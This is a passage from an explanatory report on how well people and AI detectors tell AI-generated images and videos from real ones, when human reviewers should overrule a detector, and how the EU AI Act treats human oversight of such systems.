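The value 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 6.19 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 229.

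| Fall in accuracy | Test images per period | Whole desk, at 60 a week | One person, at 10 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 62 | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| 80% to 70% | 229 | 4 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 80% to 75% | 860 | 14 weeks | 86 weeks |

If each person judged ten test images a week, the desk could detect a ten-point fall in scores by comparing one four-week period with another. At one minute per image, this would take an hour of staff time a week across the whole desk. The test is far too slow for monitoring one person, because each period would have to last nearly six months.

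These numbers assume that each test image goes to only one person. If all six people judged the same images, a few hard ones could lower everyone's score at once, and the desk might need about twice as many judgements. To notice a ten-point fall in the score for fakes or for real photographs separately, the editor would need about 229 of each per period, or eight weeks of testing. Without that, she could mistake growing suspicion for a change in skill. If she repeats the comparison every month, she can expect a false alarm about once every 20 months, so she should check a worrying result against the following month's before acting on it.

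The images for both periods should be drawn at random from the same pool to keep the difficulty constant, with images from new generators in a separate set. If accuracy falls only on the new set, the staff probably need to learn new cues. If it falls on the original pool, the cause could be a decline in their judgement or effort, but it could also be tiredness or a change of staff. To find out whether the detector caused the decline, the agency would need to give the same test to colleagues who work without it.

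## What human skill adds when the detector is usually better

The weekly self-test for a verification desk takes about an hour of staff time, which is worthwhile only if the staff catch mistakes that the detector would miss. The best AI models now judge still portraits better than the average young adult, so someone who overrules such a model every time they disagree with it will do more harm than good. People still do better on some videos and on fakes from generators that the detector doesn't recognise, so a loss of skill would matter in those cases.

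### How people and detectors compare

AI models overtook young adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones within about four weeks in the summer of 2026. The best of the 14 models that Kim and colleagues tested in June scored 87.1%, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. But scores varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic flagship, scored 64.0% because it labeled two thirds of the real photographs AI-generated, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.3% because it labeled nearly everything real.

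In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared students at the University of Florida with older, specialised detectors. On StyleGAN2 faces, two detectors scored 97% and 79%, while 2,203 students scored 49%. On ten-second videos, 1,901 students scored 63%, while the detectors scored 49% and 39%. The better video detector labelled 83% of the fake videos and 86% of the real ones as fake, so it was not telling them apart.

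In the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, researcher Brian Cahill attributes the students' advantage on video to richer cues. The choice of material probably matters as much. The researchers had removed StyleGAN2 faces with visible flaws, which left people little to find, and the video detectors had been trained on a different collection of videos.

An American judge asked researchers for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and detectors failed to flag the results, perhaps because the camera moved and his face was often small or half hidden. This led Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) to run a larger comparison on video, reported in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. They had volunteers film themselves at home doing everyday things, and made face-swapped versions of the recordings. They then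 tested 95 detectors and 200 people on these and on more polished videos from YouTube.

The highest human score comes from *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026). An investigator with law-enforcement experience judged 150 images of faces and crime scenes, with zoom as the only aid, and got 94% right. Three free detectors scored between 66% and 79%.

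| Study | Material | People | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 88.5% (aged 20–29) | 92.8% (best of 19) |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | StyleGAN2 faces | 49% | 97% (better of two) |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Short videos | 63% | 49% (better of two) |
| Postiglione and colleagues | YouTube videos | 74% | 61% (average) |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Home videos | 78% | 54% (average) |
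| Rettinger and colleagues | Faces and crime scenes | 94% (one investigator) | 79% (best of three) |

The last row is weak evidence about people because the 94% comes from a single investigator, who may be unusually good, according to a later conference abstract by Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026). The rows for Postiglione's videos compare an average person with an average detector, and an agency would buy a better detector. But when the researchers combined all the detectors' scores, accuracy rose to 87% on the YouTube videos and only to 61% on the home videos. Combining the ratings of about six people per video gave 89% and 93%, respectively. A few bad detectors pulling down the average therefore don't fully explain the detectors' trouble with home videos.

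### Where detectors fail

A typical detector scores each image and labels it AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) report that fakes from unfamiliar generators tend to score too low, so the detector labels them real. They think detectors learn superficial traces of the generators they were trained on and classify images without those traces as photographs.

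In their account, the score f(x) for an image x is an estimate of the log odds that it is fake:

f(x) = log [P(fake given x) / P(real given x)]

A detector usually labels an image fake if its score, f(x), is above 0. If a new generator lowers the scores of all its fakes by roughly the same amount, the detector can be corrected by replacing 0 with a new threshold, α. Yang and colleagues estimate α from a small sample of the new images, and one version of their method works without knowing which of those images are fake.

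Adjusting the detector's threshold using a sample of a new generator's images corrects its bias but cannot restore its sensitivity (d′). Suppose a detector correctly judges 90% of real photographs and 90% of fakes, but catches only 30% of the fakes from a new generator. On a set split evenly between real photographs and fakes, its accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, and its d′ from 2.56 to 0.76. Even the best threshold would then raise accuracy to only about 65%. People also have to notice that a new generator is in circulation before they can collect the sample.

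The three free detectors in the study by Rettinger and colleagues missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes avatars of people. One of them, DecopyAI, caught all ten StyleGAN3 faces but only one of ten from StarGAN2. Ten images per generator is a small sample, but a detector that normally caught half of HeyGen's images would miss all ten in about one in a thousand such tests.

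Compression causes a different problem for forensic programs that map irregularities in an image and leave the verdict to an analyst, because saving a photograph again or resizing it also produces irregularities. Rettinger and colleagues also tested three of these programs. With one, InVID & WeVerify, only 38% of genuine photographs were judged genuine. Another flagged a building's repeating details as copied patches.

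This problem affects people too. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* that heavy compression cut the share of fake videos that viewers caught from 73% to 66% and lowered their sensitivity.

Partial edits are hard for a detector of wholly generated images to catch, because most of the picture came from a camera. Postiglione's home videos were all face swaps, which are partial edits, but the poor lighting and moving cameras may explain the detectors' failure just as well. Forensic programs suit such edits better, since they look for a mismatch between the altered region and its surroundings. Using them, the investigators caught 79% to 84% of the conventionally altered pictures, but also raised the false alarms just described.

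Chatbots can also give different verdicts on the same picture. Kim and colleagues ran each model six times, changing the few labelled examples it saw beforehand. On average, about one image in four received a different answer at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five runs with varied examples but scored only 84.5% on one of them.

### When a person should overrule the detector

The intelligence analysts were right on 72% of images before their training. If a person with that accuracy uses a detector that is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, only the detector is right on 0.90 × 0.28 = 25.2% of images, and only the person is right on 0.72 × 0.10 = 7.2%. If she keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, she is right on the 7.2% but wrong on the 25.2%, so her accuracy stays at 72%, the same as without the detector.

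If a new generator cuts the detector's accuracy to 60%, the figures become 16.8% and 28.8%, and the person's judgment should prevail. The table also shows what happens if her own accuracy has fallen to 60%. Its last row is a hypothetical case in which she and the detector tend to misjudge the same images.

| Detector | Person | Both right | Only detector right | Only person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
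| 90% | 72% | 64.8% | 25.2% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 72% | 43.2% | 16.8% | 28.8% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 54.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 36.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 72%, shared errors | 68.0% | 22.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

While the detector works well, the person's lost skill makes hardly any difference, as long as she defers to the detector. On images from the new generator, the lost skill lowers accuracy by 12 points, because she and the detector are each right 60% of the time, and when they disagree, either is equally likely to be right.

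She gains those 12 points only if she knows when the detector is failing. Suppose one image in five comes from the new generator. Following the detector on every image gives 84% accuracy. Following it on familiar images and using her own judgment on the rest gives 86.4%. If she can't tell which images are which, she should keep following the detector until the new generator accounts for more than 60% of them.

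Her disagreements with the detector can help her find out that it has stopped working. They disagree on 32% of images in the first row of the table and 46% in the second. By the sample-size formula for the verification desk, an editor would need about 170 images from before the change and another 170 from after it to notice that rise. If staff accuracy had slipped to 60%, disagreements would rise only from 42% to 48%, and the editor would need about 850 from each period. So a desk whose staff have become less accurate would also take longer to discover that its detector has stopped working.

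A viewer should overrule a detector when her own evidence is stronger than the detector's verdict. If half the images in a set are fake, a verdict from the 90% detector has 9 to 1 odds of being right. A vague feeling that the skin looks wrong is not strong enough evidence to outweigh that, but recognising the street and knowing that the shop in the picture closed last year may well be.

If the person and the detector tend to make the same mistakes, the gap between the two middle columns doesn't change, since it always equals the difference in their accuracy. But the person can catch fewer of the detector's mistakes, 4% of images instead of 7.2% in the invented case. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because they are right on 92% of the images they agree about, compared with 96% when their errors are independent.

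The evidence is mixed on how much people's and detectors' errors overlap. Fifteen of the 19 models that Kim and colleagues tested did worse on ChatGPT-4o's portraits than on Imagen 3's, and so did people. However, the investigator and the free detectors were both wrong on only about 2% of images, roughly the share expected if their errors were independent, though the investigator made only about nine mistakes in total.

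Postiglione and colleagues go further and conclude that human and AI errors are statistically independent, because people's combined judgments and the detectors' combined judgments were never confidently wrong about the same video. This is weak evidence, because both groups made so few confident mistakes that a shared one would be surprising even if their errors were moderately related. Of 1,000 YouTube videos, the detectors confidently misjudged one and people about 19. Of 1,000 home videos, the detectors confidently misjudged nine and people about 10. A better sign that their errors differ is that averaging the two groups' judgments gave 94% on the YouTube videos, higher than either group alone. On the home videos it gave 92%, no better than people alone.

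Individual skill also matters more when several people's judgments are combined. If five people judge independently and the majority decides, the group is right 86% of the time when each person is 72% accurate, but only 68% of the time when each is 60% accurate. Real colleagues make some of the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller.

### When fakes are rare

All of this assumes that half the images are fake. Suppose instead that an agency receives 10,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-generated, and that the detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It flags 90 fakes and 990 genuine photographs, so only one flag in twelve is correct.

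If the person with 72% accuracy reviews the flagged pictures, she correctly clears 713 genuine photographs and mistakenly clears 25 fakes, so she is right 97% of the time when she overrules the label "AI-generated". If she also reviews the pictures that the detector passed, she finds seven of the ten missed fakes but wrongly flags about 2,500 genuine photographs. When fakes are rare, she should therefore be much more willing to overturn a flag than to add one.

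Most of that 97% comes from the rarity of fakes, not from her skill. Someone who cleared every flag without looking would be right 92% of the time but would let all 90 fakes through. Skill shows in how few fakes the reviewer clears by mistake. At 60% accuracy, she would clear 36 fakes instead of 25, and she would also clear fewer of the genuine photographs.

People who check a picture usually have some reason to doubt it, so fakes are probably more common among those pictures than in a whole feed. Nobody has a good estimate of either rate.

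People also judge videos differently when fakes are rare. When Josephs and colleagues reduced the share of fake videos from half to a fifth, viewers caught 55% of the fakes instead of 73%. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but they were more inclined to answer "real". The researchers take this as a sign that experiments underestimate how easily deepfakes fool people, which is true if the concern is how many fakes people miss. But answering "real" more often was a sensible way to get more answers right, and viewers would have done better to go further. With fakes at one in five and an average sensitivity (d′) of 1.29, they would have got the most answers right by saying "real" so often that they caught only about a third of the fakes.

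An editor who would much rather delay a real photograph than publish a fake should want her staff to stay more suspicious than that.

### Checks that do not depend on the eye

Overseeing a detector takes skills besides looking at pictures, such as checking who posted a picture first, whether other photographs show the same scene, and whether the event could have happened. An inspector at the site settled the question about the bridge in Lancaster. Mengdi Zhu, of the Florida team, told the university that people don't need to detect everything themselves, but should stay alert and look for supporting evidence.

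Another skill is reading provenance data. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a picture's origin and changes in a format called C2PA, which one of the forensic programs in Rettinger's test can read. In the EU, companies whose systems generate images must add a machine-readable mark to their output. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gave companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market before August 2026. A valid mark is good evidence, but a missing one proves little, because a screenshot can remove it and a forger can use software that never adds one.

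A person also has to know the tool's limits. The free detectors' confidence scores could be high even when the verdict was wrong, so Rettinger and colleagues advise investigators to record which tools they used, the tools' known weaknesses, and the date they used them, since the tools keep changing.

A chatbot's reasons are no more reliable than its confidence as a sign that its answer is right. The models that Kim and colleagues tested often cited over-smooth skin. When they did, they were 24 points more accurate than usual on AI-generated portraits but 78 points less accurate on real photographs, because they cited smooth skin when they had answered "AI", whether or not that answer was right.

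These other skills may keep their value longer than visual ones. A reverse image search, for example, works the same way whichever generator made the picture. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found that no gaze pattern reliably separates synthetic images from real ones, and that telling them apart got harder as visible flaws disappeared. Newer images are not always harder, though, since the newest portraits in the experiment by Guo and colleagues were easier to identify than StyleGAN's.

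Source checks can't fully replace judging pictures by eye, because a person needs a reason to start checking. A newsroom can require a source check for every picture it publishes, so it matters less whether anyone found the picture odd. Someone scrolling through hundreds of pictures a day has no such rule and checks only what looks wrong. People can also hand source checks over to a chatbot, as the participants in the month-long news study largely did, so source-checking skills need practice too.

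### Should people keep the skill?

The case for letting the skill go is that the joint result of person and detector is what counts. If people with a detector catch more fakes and wrongly flag fewer genuine photographs than people alone ever did, it is hard to say who is worse off because they can no longer judge images unaided. van de Sande and colleagues made this argument about colonoscopy, where they saw effort moving to other parts of the job. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker sums up this side as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

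For images, this case is stronger than it may sound. Most people have little skill to lose, and practice takes time. People who trust their own judgment too much can also make the results less accurate by overruling a good detector, as the judges did with the lie-detection software.

The first reason to keep human skill is that the AI can fail. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warns in the same collection that a cyber-attack or a compromised system could suddenly remove the AI, and that patients could then be worse off than before it arrived. Tucker also gives the other side's answer, that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A popular detector with a blind spot misjudges the same fake for everyone who uses it, while a careless editor's mistakes affect only one agency's pictures.

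Ordinary outages are a fairly weak reason to maintain human skill. If a detector is unavailable 1% of the time and the skill adds 12 percentage points of accuracy during outages, the average gain is about a tenth of a point. A second detector from another company would probably be a cheaper backup, but it would not have helped with the HeyGen images, which got past all three of the free tools. New generators are a better reason, because they can defeat several detectors at once and a forger can choose one for that reason.

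Human skill also matters for accountability. A police officer who tells a court that a photograph is genuine, or an editor who refuses to publish one, owes people a reason, and someone who can't assess the picture can only repeat the AI's verdict. But skill alone won't make someone challenge the AI. Tucker points out that an expert may find it less risky to agree with the AI than to defend overruling it.

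The two sides disagree more about whether people in general should keep up this skill than about whether any particular person should. Accountability and new image generators are reasons for investigators and verification desks to maintain it, since they have time to examine images and others rely on their judgements. Those reasons are much weaker for asking every phone user to practise judging portraits.

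### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act names automation bias outright. Article 14 concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables its human overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions
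- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people's stated distrust of a detector did not predict how often they followed it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of including this psychological concept in the Act. The right to reverse an output is also of little use to an overseer who cannot tell when the output is wrong. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article mentions testing whether overseers can still do the task without the system.

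When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for judging whether a picture is authentic.

The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include systems that police or prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. The list also covers systems that help authorities examine asylum and visa applications, including the evidence in them, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* includes police tools that check whether pictures are deepfakes among its examples. The high-risk category does not include software that only enhances an image or software that sorts suspected child abuse material for priority without judging it as evidence.

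The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include practical examples of this kind. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and a court could interpret the rules differently. Whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on its intended use, so it is less clear whether the list covers an officer pasting a photograph into a general chatbot. It doesn't cover a newspaper's detector or a member of the public asking Grok about a video.

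These oversight duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists their original start date as 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys an image detector in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than two years before Article 14 applies.

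The same amendment softened a duty that does apply to newsrooms. The Act used to require every organisation that uses AI professionally to ensure that its staff understood AI well enough. Now the organisation must take measures to help them develop that understanding.
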